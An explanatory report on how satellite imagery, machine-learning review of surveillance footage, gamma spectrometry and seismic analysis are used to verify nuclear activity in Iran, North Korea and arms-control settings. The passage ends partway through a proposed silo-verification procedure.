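At Yongbyon in North Korea, the team looked for movement in two reactor buildings between 2015 and 2022 and found nothing substantial. This is useful for safety, because the river beside the site often threatens to flood it. But it doesn't show whether the reactors were running, since a building can stay still either way.

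### Heat as a sign of operation

Thermal images can help analysts tell whether a reactor is running. A large power reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest, often some 2,000 megawatts, into water or air. Analysts can compare water temperatures near the outlet and upstream. A reactor's plutonium output depends on how much heat it has produced, so a record of when it ran helps them estimate how much plutonium it could have made.

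Small reactors are harder to monitor. If one released 20 megawatts of heat into a river flowing at 10 cubic metres a second, the fully mixed water would be only about half a degree warmer. The water would be warmer near the outlet, but each Landsat thermal pixel is about 100 metres across. If water 5 degrees warmer than its surroundings filled a tenth of a pixel, the pixel would appear about half a degree warmer, a difference that weather or a tide could also cause.

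Analysts apply the same reasoning to other plants. Daily NK's *North Korean uranium plant ramps operations under cover darkness* used thermal data from Landsat-8 and Landsat-9 to argue that the Pyongsan uranium concentrate plant was more active than the year before. Warmer buildings are reasonable evidence of more activity, but they do not show how much concentrate the plant produced.

### Iran's bombed sites

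Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel attacked on 13 June and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had stopped its verification work and withdrawn its inspectors. By late February 2026, inspectors had returned and visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but they had not entered any of the bombed facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

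For those, the agency relied on commercial satellite images. In December 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported activity near the bombed sites but no satellite evidence of renewed enrichment, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. This was only weakly reassuring, because a working centrifuge hall gives a satellite little to detect. Natanz's electrical system still looked destroyed in January, which was better evidence against enrichment there because centrifuges need a steady power supply.

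The first major change visible at any of the bombed sites appeared that winter. *Satellite photos show activity at Iran nuclear sites*, an Associated Press report in The Independent, described new roofs over two damaged buildings. Iran built one over the main above-ground enrichment building at Natanz in December and finished another at Isfahan in early January. The images showed where and when the roofs went up. Three outside experts inferred that Iran wanted to hide a salvage operation and was not rebuilding. This is plausible because neither building looked ready for use, but the roofs blocked the view that could have confirmed it.

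At Isfahan, analysts also watched the entrances to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. In the January images, earth filled two of the tunnels, while Iran appeared to have cleared the third and built walls near its entrance. *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026) reports that Iran had buried all three by mid-February. The IAEA had meanwhile seen vehicles regularly at the entrance, and it cited them in a letter on 6 February asking Iran for an inspection and a check of the uranium. The images gave inspectors a specific reason to ask for access, but Iran did not grant it.

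Images are much better at showing damage, because a collapsed building is large, sudden and hard to mistake for anything else. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the imaging company Vantor compared photographs of Natanz taken a day apart. The photographs showed new damage to several buildings and to the vehicle entrances of the underground enrichment plant, the Associated Press (2026) reported, though damage at an entrance reveals little about the halls below. The IAEA also used commercial images to identify severe damage at a heavy water plant and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

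### Pickaxe Mountain

Neither country had struck Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometres south of Natanz, by September 2026, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published a detailed study of it. In 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage of a centrifuge assembly plant, Iran had announced a replacement near Natanz. The IAEA has asked for information about the mountain and access to it, but has reportedly received no answer.

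CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) combined six years of Sentinel-1 radar with optical images from Sentinel-2 and two sharper commercial images. It divides the work into three phases: heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and then a surge. The evidence for the surge came from different methods:

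| Data | What changed | What CSIS inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 radar | Stronger echoes along every road and near the tunnel entrances | Heavier use of the site |
| Sentinel-2 optical images | Less bare soil along the same roads | Little fresh digging on the surface |
| Sharper images, July and August 2026 | New concrete on roads and entrances; spoil heaps flattened or removed | A probable move from excavation to building inside the mountain |

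Stronger radar echoes could have come from vehicles, stored materials or compacted ground, so identifying the cause required the detail in the sharper images. The study also found no change at the neighbouring Natanz complex, which makes weather or season an unlikely explanation for the surge. But CSIS gives no threshold or error rate for its change detection, so readers cannot judge how large a difference had to be to count as change.

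The conclusion that Pickaxe was probably not yet ready to enrich uranium depended more on the analysts' judgement. They pointed to the continuing construction, the absence of tighter security inside the site, and the lack of vehicles other than those for building work. Construction is visible for months, but a few sharp images could easily miss vehicles that come and go. CSIS writes that it would need to study daily activity to learn the site's routine. It could neither confirm nor reject an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in the autumn of 2025.

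In a memorandum with the United States dated 17 June 2026, Iran agreed to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme. CSIS found from the images that construction at Pickaxe had continued at a high rate while the memorandum applied. Whether the construction broke the agreement depends partly on whether the mountain is part of the nuclear programme, which the images could not show.

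Press reports can blur the difference between detecting activity and explaining it. *Satellite images reveal surge in building activity at Iranian nuclear site* (Gooch, 2026) began by reporting that the IAEA had confirmed "nuclear activity" at Pickaxe, but further down it reported the agency as saying only that there was activity.

Analysts also have to watch a tunnel complex in another mountain near Pickaxe, which dates from 2007 and apparently lay dormant for more than a decade. Iran has since hardened its entrances. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* suggests that Iran may have moved enriched uranium there during the June 2025 war. The hardened entrances are consistent with this, but Iran would have had reason to protect almost any military tunnel after the bombing.

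In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security described another underground site, at Behjatabad, midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe. Vantor had dated its construction from archived Sentinel-2 images. Clearing began between 7 and 12 December 2025, a road appeared by 11 January, and work on the first tunnel area was visible by 3 April. Archived images can thus date a project to within days once someone has noticed it. The images did not reveal the site's purpose. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) quotes a researcher who thought it could be a missile base because its tunnel entrances resemble those at other bases. The institute also thought a military use possible but could not rule out a nuclear one.

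### What no image can measure

No algorithm can use satellite images to measure enrichment or the size of a stockpile under a roof or inside a mountain. Visible light does not pass through a roof, and the radar wavelengths used by imaging satellites do not penetrate metres of rock. Thermal sensors record only the temperature of the outer surface. Uranium emits gamma rays, but its container, the rock and the atmosphere absorb them before they reach orbit. More images and better models can improve the analysis of traffic, construction and power supplies, but those are indirect evidence of what is happening inside.

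The spoil heap at Pickaxe can help to show how much space Iran has excavated, but not how deep that space is or what is in it. Some analysts have used the volume of excavated rock to estimate that the halls lie 80 to 100 metres down, but CSIS points out that a tunnel produces about the same amount of spoil whether workers dig it horizontally, upwards or downwards.

A stockpile is even harder to monitor because it can be very small. When the attacks began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Iran held it as uranium hexafluoride, which in solid form would occupy about 130 litres, less than a typical bathtub holds. Its containers take up more room, but ordinary lorries could carry them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the IAEA as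 the strikes began that it had already taken "special measures" to protect nuclear equipment and materials. If those measures included moving uranium, later images of the bombed buildings would not show where it went.

In February 2026 the IAEA wrote that without access it could not "confirm the nature and purpose of the activities" it had seen at Natanz, Fordow and other sites. In June, its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency "cannot provide any information on the current size ...". The agency also could not account for Iran's centrifuges, because in February 2021 it had lost access to the workshops that make and test them. The 440.9-kilogram figure therefore describes the stockpile on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the rest was an estimate.

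Access has narrowed since then. The agency stopped its inspections again when the February attacks began, and later resumed them only at Bushehr. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that by November the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Grossi told the board that month that Bushehr was the only place his staff had inspected in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from returning to the bombed facilities. Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances".

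One declared plant cannot even be watched with confidence. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan. But the agency told its member states in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

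## Sorting camera footage, radiation spectra and seismic records

If a state grants access, inspectors can use cameras and radiation detectors to collect evidence inside buildings that satellites see only from above. Seismic stations can detect an underground nuclear test without access to the site. Machine learning is closest to routine use in reviewing camera footage, for which European inspectors were rolling out a new tool in 2026.

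### What a footage reviewer has to find

A reactor's used fuel contains plutonium. The fuel cools in a pond for years before workers move it to dry storage in heavy shielded containers called casks. Inspectors check the footage of these movements against the operator's declaration. If the operator declared that one cask left the pond on Tuesday, the footage should show one leaving that day and none on Wednesday. Reviewers must also look for signs that someone has diverted material, according to the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* (2020).

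*Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (2021) reported that inspectors at some facilities spend several working days on average reviewing one month of video. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes the software that the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, developed to replace a tool more than two decades old. The new software plays footage from several cameras in sync, so a reviewer can follow a cask from one room to the next.

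The software also has motion detection, which usually compares successive pictures of an area the reviewer has marked and flags those in which enough pixels change. It needs no training, but it cannot distinguish a cask from a worker or a passing shadow, so most of its flags are false alarms.

A neural network can learn to recognise the cask itself. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (*Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, 2024) trained networks to identify cask movements at power plants with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. Footage from these plants is especially burdensome to review. The plants' cameras send images to IAEA servers, where the networks search them. The review software then flags the events and fills in a draft report for the inspector to check.

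Thomas and colleagues write that the networks were far more accurate in tests than motion detection. That comparison mainly concerns false alarms. Motion detection seldom misses a cask, because an object that large almost always changes many pixels as it crosses the picture. A network could therefore be much more accurate overall than motion detection and still miss more casks.

A missed cask matters much more than a false alarm. If an inspector needs two minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 700 of them take about 23 hours. A single large cask can hold enough plutonium for a bomb. Even if the missed cask was moved for a legitimate reason, the inspectors' record no longer matches the operator's, and they may have to verify fuel that is already sealed inside. Developers therefore have good reason to set a low threshold and accept extra false alarms.

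### Training a model for each camera

The main obstacle has been a shortage of labelled images. The objects and activities that matter differ between types of facility, so a model trained at one plant may not work at another. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023) explains that labelling a large set of images for every task would take too much effort. The footage is also too sensitive for inspectorates to send to an outside labelling company.

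*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) presents the Next Generation Model Trainer, a tool that lets inspectors train models themselves while they review footage. The team included staff from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Euratom, the IAEA and a university in Valencia. The tool trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest in the picture. A fixed camera always shows the same pond and crane, so its model has a much easier task than one that must recognise casks at every plant.

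Each model combines a large vision network, already trained on other images, with a small classifier. The network converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar pictures get similar embeddings. The classifier learns to separate the embeddings of relevant pictures from the rest. Only the classifier needs training for the new camera, so a few examples can be enough. *Active learning for image retrieval via visual similarity metrics and semantic features* (2024) describes an earlier method from the same group that needed no labels in advance and took only minutes to train for a single camera.

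Two techniques reduce the labelling further. With active learning, the software chooses which pictures the inspector should label next, usually those the classifier is least certain about. With label propagation, it copies a label to other pictures that look nearly the same. If a cask stands in one place for an hour, a single click might label every picture from that hour. The inspector labels a few pictures, the software retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats until the classifier rarely makes mistakes.

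In one six-month period, the tool cut the number of events that inspectors had to review from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). At two minutes an event, that would shorten the review from 23 hours to 22 minutes. The models went through lengthy testing with inspectors, and Euratom was introducing the tool at nuclear installations across the EU in May 2026.

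The figure comes from the tool's developer and measures saved work, not recall. The centre says that the tool still finds "everything that matters", but gives no count of real events or missed ones. Even if all 11 events were real and the tool had missed none, that would be weak evidence of high recall, because a tool that missed one real event in five would still find all 11 about one time in twelve.

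Checking a small sample of the events that the tool rejected would not help inspectors much. If one of the 689 rejections were wrong, an inspector who reviewed a random tenth of them would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A better test would be to run the tool on old footage from enough cameras to include several hundred cask movements, all already found by people.

### Searching footage with words

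Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, have tried to avoid labelling altogether. In *FatCat*, they use multimodal foundation models, large general-purpose models that handle both images and text. Developers typically train these models on millions of captioned pictures, so that a picture and its description receive similar embeddings. A reviewer can then type a phrase such as "a crane lifting a white cylinder", and the software ranks the pictures by how closely they match it.

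The team used the toolkit at a training exercise to capture images representative of safeguards work. It ran object detection on them overnight and showed the results on the last day. Participants liked being able to search with words. Their reaction suggests that inspectors would use the system, but it is little evidence of how many casks the system would miss.

Text search lets a reviewer look for something nobody expected when the system was built, but the captions used in training seldom describe nuclear equipment. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues list the lack of pretrained models for relevant objects among the main difficulties of the field. An inspector could combine the two methods by using text search to find the first few pictures of a new object, then using those pictures to train a classifier for that camera.

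### How camera models fail

A model built for one camera depends on the scene staying much the same. If a technician moves the camera, or the operator replaces the lights or buys casks of a new shape, the model may start to miss events. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Inspectors can often spot the cause and retrain the model, but only if someone reviews the footage.

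Deliberate diversion is harder to detect because the inspectors' examples show ordinary declared movements, and an operator secretly removing fuel would have reason to avoid an ordinary cask or the usual route. At the IAEA's 2020 workshop, Saimir Baci, drawing on experience with self-driving cars, described algorithms that flag anything out of the ordinary instead of looking for a particular object. These algorithms have trouble distinguishing a suspicious event from a harmless new routine, so a plant starting a maintenance campaign would set off many false alarms.

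Synthetic training images can mislead these models too. Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial intelligence and its convergence with nuclear safety, security and safeguards* describes a 2023 study in which Sandia trained models on synthetic images of uranium hexafluoride containers and tested them on real images. According to the study, models can learn features irrelevant to their task.

For these reasons the inspectorates keep people in charge of the review. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in December 2025 that the agency uses AI on surveillance footage, but that it "still needs a human to make sure it is right" (Nuclear Engineering International, *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*). The human check works well for false alarms, which inspectors see and reject, but it catches few missed events unless inspectors also look at footage the model did not flag.

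### Measuring uranium enrichment

Cameras show that a container moved, but inspectors need radiation measurements to confirm what is in it. In a gamma spectrum, uranium-235 has a strong peak at 185.7 kiloelectronvolts (keV). The peak has some width because the detector measures each energy with a small error. Software fits a curve to the peak, subtracts the background, and calculates how many gamma rays produced the peak.

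Inspectors can use the same peak to measure how enriched the uranium is. Uranium absorbs most of its own gamma rays, so only those from a thin outer layer reach the detector. If the sample is thick enough and the detector measures a fixed area of it, adding more uranium behind that layer does not raise the count, which depends mainly on the share of uranium-235. Inspectors calibrate the detector with a sample of known enrichment, then correct for differences in container walls and chemical form.

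The physics behind this method is well understood, and inspectors do not need a neural network to identify a clean uranium peak. Machine learning is more useful when the signal is weak, when several peaks overlap, or when the detector responds unevenly. The M400, a detector the IAEA is adopting, has this last problem. Its cadmium zinc telluride crystal works at room temperature and measures gamma energies much more sharply than the sodium iodide in the agency's older handheld instruments.

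The M400 can roughly locate where in its four crystals each gamma ray interacted. In *Data-driven performance optimization of gamma spectrometers with many channels* (2025), Vavrek, Parrilla and colleagues divided the crystals into 24,200 small volumes called voxels. Some voxels produce sharp peaks in the spectrum, while others, often near the edges, produce blurred ones. Discarding the poor voxels sharpens the spectrum but also discards gamma rays, so the measurement takes longer. The number of possible selections has more than 7,000 digits, so they cannot all be tried.

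The team's program, spectre-ml, narrows the search by grouping similar voxels. It arranges their spectra in a table X, with one row for each voxel, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers:

X ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a basic spectral shape, and W records how much of each shape a voxel's spectrum contains. The program groups voxels with similar values in W, usually into two to seven groups. It then ranks the groups by performance, adds them together one at a time from best to worst, and keeps the combination with the lowest uncertainty.

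In *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay*, Vavrek, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) combined this program with the software the IAEA uses to calculate enrichment. They tested it on real measurements from six M400 detectors at US national laboratories. They used a sample enriched to 4.46 per cent for calibration and treated another, certified at 1.942 per cent, as the unknown.

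After 30 minutes of measurement, using the selected voxels reduced the uncertainty by 20 per cent on average, and by 12 to 26 per cent on individual detectors. The average fell from about 1 per cent of the measured enrichment to about 0.8 per cent. If inspectors question a declaration only when the difference is at least three times the uncertainty, the smallest discrepancy they could act on would fall from about 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

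The selected voxels also matched the precision of an ordinary 30-minute measurement about ten times faster on average. This figure overstates the method's advantage because, after 30 minutes, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from how poorly the fitted curve matches the peak, which further counting does little to reduce. Compared with an ordinary 5-minute measurement, the speedup was about fourfold. In the first minute or so, the selection usually made the uncertainty worse because it discarded too many gamma rays.

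A smaller uncertainty does not make the answer more accurate, as three of the detectors illustrate:

| Detector's laboratory | Measured enrichment, all voxels | Measured enrichment, selected voxels | Certified value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 1.935 ± 0.020% | 1.937 ± 0.015% | 1.942% |
| Sandia | 1.875 ± 0.021% | 1.901 ± 0.016% | 1.942% |
| Los Alamos | 1.951 ± 0.020% | 2.004 ± 0.016% | 1.942% |

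The Los Alamos detector's reading was nearly right before the selection, but afterwards it was off by almost four times the stated uncertainty. In an inspection, an error that large could look like evidence of a false declaration. Of the six detectors' readings, three moved closer to the certified value and three moved further away. Vavrek and colleagues found no obvious bias, but one could easily go unnoticed in a test with six detectors and one unknown sample.

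A program that aims only for a low uncertainty in the fit may also discard good voxels whose peaks have a shape the fitting formula describes poorly. Simpler methods are sometimes better. On a plutonium peak in the first study, the learned groups cut the uncertainty from 1.23 to 1.01 per cent, but a simple procedure that added voxels in order of quality reached 0.87 per cent.

Unlike a neural network that analyzes the whole spectrum, the program only selects which parts of the detector to use, and the IAEA's established software still calculates the enrichment. Inspectors can therefore compare the results with and without the selection and explain both to the state concerned.

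### Estimating the yield of a very small nuclear test

Gamma spectra might also help to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because it lacks ratification by the United States, China, Russia and other key states. Most nuclear-armed states observe the ban voluntarily. They interpret it as allowing subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium but the fission chain reaction dies out by itself. If the chain reaction sustains itself even briefly, the experiment is supercritical and breaks the ban.

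The United States alleged in 2019 that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very small supercritical tests, and it published more details about China in February 2026. Such tests are hard to detect from a distance because they may release as little energy as a few grams or kilograms of TNT. The treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions above 100 tons of TNT equivalent anywhere in the world and smaller ones in some regions.

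de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, propose measuring the debris. States usually carry out these tests in underground chambers, inside a steel vessel strong enough to contain the blast. Fission products stay in the vessel, and some of their gamma rays pass through its wall. An inspector with a detector 20 centimetres from the vessel could compare those peaks with a peak from the leftover plutonium. In simplified form, the ratio of a fission product's peak to the plutonium peak is:

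R = k × S × D × (b + c × Y ÷ m)

Here Y is the yield, the energy released by fission, and m is the mass of plutonium-239. S describes how the vessel and other materials weaken the two gamma rays, D describes how much the fission product has decayed since the test, and b is the amount of that product present before the test. The constants k and c come from nuclear data. The inspector wants to find Y but may not know S, D, b or m. Doubling both Y and m would leave the expression unchanged.

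Shielding and decay affect each fission product differently, so a model that compares many ratios can partly separate their effects from that of the yield. The team used 82 ratios. Its best model was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees and trains each one to correct the errors of the earlier ones. One version classifies whether a test exceeded a chosen limit, and another estimates the yield.

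All the training data came from simulation, because states do not publish spectra from such tests. The team simulated every combination of 1,000 yields, 11 intervals between test and measurement, six vessel thicknesses, and ten masses and two shapes of plutonium, for a total of 1.32 million tests. Each test had five measurement times, with ten randomly noised versions for each time, which produced 66 million spectra.

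For a limit of 1 kilogram of TNT, the model was right more than 95 per cent of the time when the true yield was 100 grams above or below the limit. For a limit of 10 kilograms, it missed 2 per cent of tests at 13 kilograms and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of tests at 9 kilograms. Inspectors who relied on this measurement alone would therefore falsely accuse a state testing at 9 kilograms about one time in eight. The model's estimates of the yield itself were off by an average of 12.4 per cent.

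These are good results for a first study, but they come from simulated spectra. The test spectra had the same plutonium masses and vessel thicknesses as the training spectra, so the model was not tested on values in between. The team also excluded spectra in which the plutonium peak was too faint to detect, which removed a quarter of those with the smallest mass of plutonium. A real vessel could contain equipment, uneven debris or traces of earlier experiments that the simulation leaves out.

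The team also tested the model on conditions outside its training range, and its errors rose sharply, so they recommend training on a wide range of conditions. Giving the model the plutonium mass or the time since the test improved some results, but a wrong value would make them worse. A state that supplied those figures could influence the estimate unless inspectors could check them independently. Satellite images of preparations at a test site could help inspectors check the date of the test.

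Even a perfect estimate of the yield would not always settle whether a state had broken the rule, which concerns whether the chain reaction sustained itself. The spectrum does not show this directly. According to the team's earlier work, a subcritical test cannot release more than the equivalent of a few tens of grams of TNT, so a higher yield would prove a violation. A lower yield would not show whether the test was subcritical. The researchers suggest that a limit on yield would be easier to verify. During the treaty negotiations, the United States had proposed a limit of 1.8 kilograms and Britain a limit of 45 kilograms, before states agreed on zero.

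### Separating explosions from earthquakes

Monitors can observe larger tests from a distance. The test-ban treaty's preparatory commission collects data from its monitoring network at a centre in Vienna. Software there first searches for sudden rises in the signal at each seismic station. It then tries to match signals from different stations that could have come from the same event, and estimates each event's location, depth and size.

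Many seismic events are too deep to be explosions, since nobody can place a bomb 50 kilometres underground. For shallow events, analysts compare different kinds of seismic wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong P waves, the compression waves that arrive first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger S waves, which shake the ground from side to side and arrive later. Earthquakes also tend to produce larger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions with equally strong P waves.

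These differences are clearest for large events. A small explosion may rise above the background noise at only a few stations, and rock can weaken an earthquake's S waves until the earthquake resembles an explosion. A state could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. Analysts cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size from seismic data. The strongest proof of a nuclear explosion is radioactive gas such as xenon, which may take days or weeks to reach a station or may never escape the ground.

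Learned models can help at each stage. A neural network trained on signals that analysts have already marked can find faint arrivals that a simple signal-strength rule would miss. NET-VISA, a statistical program developed for the treaty's network, matches signals. It uses past records to estimate how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, then searches for the set of events that best explains all the signals. It also counts missing signals as evidence, since a supposed event probably did not happen if a sensitive station nearby recorded nothing.

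Classifiers that label an event as an earthquake or an explosion have a more basic problem, a lack of recent nuclear tests to learn from. The only tests any state has announced this century are the six that North Korea carried out at one site between 2006 and 2017. Developers can add older tests, but different instruments recorded many of those. They can also use mine and quarry blasts, though these often consist of many small charges set off in sequence, and a model that learned that pattern could miss a single large explosion. A model trained in one region may also fail in another, where the rock transmits the waves differently.

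One way to train a model with fewer recordings of explosions is to train it on earthquakes first. PNNL (2026) describes SeisModal, a foundation model that combines seismic recordings with other information about earthquakes, such as their location, magnitude and intensity, and that researchers can adapt to other questions. The US government's nuclear nonproliferation research office funds the project, which also involves four other national laboratories. Earthquakes are plentiful, so the model can learn what seismic waves normally look like, but developers would still need recordings of explosions to train it to distinguish them from earthquakes and to measure its errors.

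Those errors would have to be very rare. Suppose the network records 40,000 natural events in a year and a classifier labels one in 1,000 of them as an explosion. Analysts would have 40 false alarms to investigate, even in a year without a test.

Analysts at the data centre therefore review the automatic list before the commission issues its final bulletin. They check each event's recordings, correct the arrival times, remove events the software assembled from unrelated signals, and add events it missed. Their corrections can serve as training data, although a model trained on them will also learn any habits the analysts share. After the review, the centre screens out events that are clearly natural. The commission does not declare whether any of the remaining events was a nuclear test, because the treaty leaves that judgement to its member states.

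## Verifying nuclear arsenals by satellite

New START, the last treaty that limited the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026 and has not been replaced. It limited each state to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and let each send inspectors to check the other's compliance. President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", according to ZNetwork's *Save New START*. Some researchers propose that the two states verify each other's arsenals by satellite instead of sending inspectors, with machine learning to help count the weapons.

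### What the inspectors counted

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but a missile looks the same from outside whether it carries one warhead or several. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads in person. According to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), the inspectors chose one missile at a base, and their hosts showed them its front section, which holds the re-entry vehicles (the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere). A cover hid the design, but the inspectors could count the bumps underneath and compare the total with the number declared for that missile. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

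Each state could carry out 18 inspections a year, at most ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. If a state had put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. The inspections therefore could not confirm the total number of warheads, but they made large-scale cheating risky.

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In January 2025 the US State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations. The evidence is better for launchers, which are large and slow to build, than for warheads. Both states could add hundreds of warheads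 to their existing missiles without building new launchers.

### Showing weapons to satellites

During the Cold War, the superpowers checked arms limits largely with "national technical means", such as spy satellites, and promised not to interfere with each other's. They complied with the SALT II agreement on this basis until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified it. Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", in which each state also helps the other's satellites to see its weapons. The United States did something similar in the early 1990s, when it cut up old B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for Soviet and later Russian satellites to photograph.

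The two states would first reaffirm the New START limits and resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of their weapons. They would then expose those weapons as follows:

| Item | What the state would expose | What satellites could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | The inside, with the door open | Whether it appears to hold a missile | Whether a dummy or a cover is fooling the camera |
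| Submarine in port | The missile tubes, with the hatches open | Whether the tubes appear loaded | Whether a shape in a tube is a missile or a seal |
| Heavy bomber | The aircraft, with a code painted on top | Its type and location | The location of aircraft under cover |
| Road-mobile launcher | The vehicle, outside its garage, with a code or marking | The number at the base | The number away on patrol |
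| Warheads on a missile | The re-entry vehicles, with the nose cover off | The maximum number of warheads | Whether each vehicle is nuclear or a decoy |
| Stored warheads | Roads and doors fitted with obstacles or reflectors | Signs of heavy traffic | Whether a few weapons have moved |

The inspecting state would choose the launcher and the time window, and the host would open the silo or hatch as the satellite passed. The number of checks each year would be limited, but Morić and Korda think states could allow more of them than the on-site inspections allowed under New START, because the checks disturb a base less than a visit by inspectors.

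Satellites would also have to watch for secret loading between checks. A Sandia study from 2000 estimated that crews need about 12 hours to load a large Russian missile into its silo, so satellites would have to pass over more than once every 12 hours. Images with pixels 1.2 to 2.5 metres wide are sharp enough to show an open silo door, and coarser images can show the cranes and support vehicles. A state could describe the work as maintenance, but an unusual amount of maintenance would look suspicious.

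Counting warheads requires much sharper images. A re-entry vehicle is roughly half a metre wide at its base, so it would be about two pixels across in the best ordinary commercial images, which have 30-centimetre pixels. In one such image of a submarine, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps in the open tubes were missile canisters or watertight seals. American spy satellites can take sharper images than these. From a classified photograph of a failed Iranian launch that Trump posted in 2019, analysts worked out that the satellites had a resolution of at least 10 centimetres.

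The states could avoid counting warheads by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. New START did this for bombers, counting each as one warhead. But the assigned number may differ from the number a missile carries. If it is the most the missile can carry, a state gets no credit for removing warheads, and if it is lower, the state can add warheads without breaking the rule.

Machine learning has a limited role in the proposal. At air bases, a model would detect, classify and count bombers in SAR images. In clear weather, the system would direct a higher-resolution optical satellite to the aircraft so that remote inspectors could read the painted codes. Morić and Korda illustrate the automated counting with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian bomber base.

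Even a model with a good detection rate can often miscount. A model that finds each bomber 95 per cent of the time will find all 20 bombers at a base in only 36 per cent of images. Repeated passes help if the misses are random, but not if the model always misses an aircraft parked beside a particular hangar. The painted codes would help in that case, because a remote inspector could see which aircraft on the declared list had not yet appeared.

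A model's other task would be to monitor weapon storage sites. New START did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 and the United States about 200. The host country could lay metal chains or compacted sand across the access roads. A passing lorry would disturb them, and a model would detect the change in the phase of the radar signal and alert inspectors. Concrete blocks in front of the doors would make removing a weapon slower and force the host to bring in heavy equipment. Morić and Korda accept that a state could still move a few weapons unseen.

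### Proving that silos are empty

Cooperative technical means need two willing states. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, proposes a method that one state can use alone, called "demonstrative verification". The state makes a public promise, publishes the procedure for checking it, and then carries out the procedure so that anyone with access to commercial satellite images can follow it.

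Missile silos are easy to find by satellite, but the images do not show whether they are loaded. China has recently built roughly 350 silos, including those that researchers discovered in 2021, but independent experts think it has loaded only about 30 of them. The United States keeps missiles in 400 of its 450 silos.

Patton and Podvig take as their example a state with 300 silos that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. It wants to prove this without revealing which silos are loaded. The procedure has five steps:

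1. The state publishes the name and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and adds a long random number to each name. It then runs each entry through a hash function, a calculation that turns text into a string of characters from which nobody can practically recover the original. It publishes the 200 strings, so it cannot later change the list without being caught.
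3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks two entries. Patton and Podvig suggest a service at the University of Chile, which draws on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport, among other sources.
4. The state reveals the two entries, for example "Silo D-96" and "Silo E-15" with their random numbers. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the results match the published strings.
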